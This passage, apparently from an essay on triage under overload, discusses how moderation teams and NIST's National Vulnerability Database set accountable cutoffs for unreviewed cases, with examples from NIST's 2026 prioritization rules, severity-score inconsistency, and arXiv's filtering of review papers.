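In a permanent overload, reviewers work through the unflagged queue almost in order of arrival. At a capacity of 5,000, they would be opening cases about 17 days old after one month and about 34 days old after two. If most of the harm happens in the first two days, these reviews prevent very little. Choosing at random from the current day's cases would reach 44% of them in time. A team in that position should end the age bonus once a review is no longer useful, and openly record the older cases as removed.

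### Removal that someone answers for

Someone can defend or reverse a cutoff if it has a written threshold, a named approver, an end date, notice to the people affected and a way to reopen a case. A platform's head of moderation might approve a rule that until 31 March nobody will review the lowest-scored half of reported posts, except for 300 a day drawn at random. The approval should state how many harmful posts the rule is expected to miss, which is about two a day if the scores work as assumed above. The rule should lapse on its end date unless the approver renews it. Otherwise it can stay in force for years, as Meta's pandemic measure did, which was still closing appeals more than three years later.

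The NVD now has a publicly announced cutoff, which NIST (2026) introduced on 15 April after receiving a draft of the critical evaluation. Analysts give priority to three groups of entries (NIST, 2026; The Hacker News, 2026): flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. All other entries still appear in the database but are labelled as not scheduled for analysis. NIST moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into the same category.

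This meets three of the five conditions. NIST published the criteria, every entry shows its status, and anyone can email to ask for an analysis. On its *Vulnerability Status* page, NVD states that an entry may be unscheduled because of limited resources, which is franker than telling users that a decision was working as intended. But NIST promises to schedule requests only "as resources allow", and in the announcement it gives no end date and names no official who approved the change.

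Taking requests probably works better here than it would for reported posts, because a company that uses the affected software can see that an entry has no analysis and has a reason to ask for one.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. In Computer Weekly, the critic Calderone points out that the submitter is often the vendor. He cites a flaw in an F5 product that was scored 8.7 for five months, until a reclassification raised the score to 9.8 while attackers were already exploiting the flaw. A second score might have caught the mistake, but these scores aren't very consistent. When the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had pairs of its specialists score 69 flaws, they agreed on the full assessment for only eight. This inconsistency is a good reason to base a cutoff on known attacks and on who uses the software, as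 NIST does, rather than on severity scores alone.

AI apparently had no part in setting or applying these criteria. It does add to the inflow by helping people find more flaws, and it may later add to the capacity to analyze them. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced in August that the agency had begun building AI agents to help with the analysis. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST also asked the public how the database should use AI and automation.

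The cutoff is unlikely to end soon without such help. The inspectors projected in May that the year's new entries would exceed 60,000. By 18 November, disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, its highest total, so at that rate it would cover well under half of this year's entries. An end date would require someone to review these numbers and decide whether the criteria still make sense.

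Besides limiting submissions, arXiv has announced a cutoff. According to The Decoder, it now relies more on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers in computer science, because its volunteer moderators can't check them in depth. AI-generated articles prompted this rule, but people made it too. Authors can see which kinds of paper it covers and know to get those papers through peer review first.

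Publishing an exact threshold is riskier when people are trying to get below it. If a security team announced the score below which its software closes alerts, attackers would know what score to stay under. The team can instead share the threshold and the estimated misses with senior managers and auditors, and tell its customers that some alerts get no human review and how to ask for an investigation.
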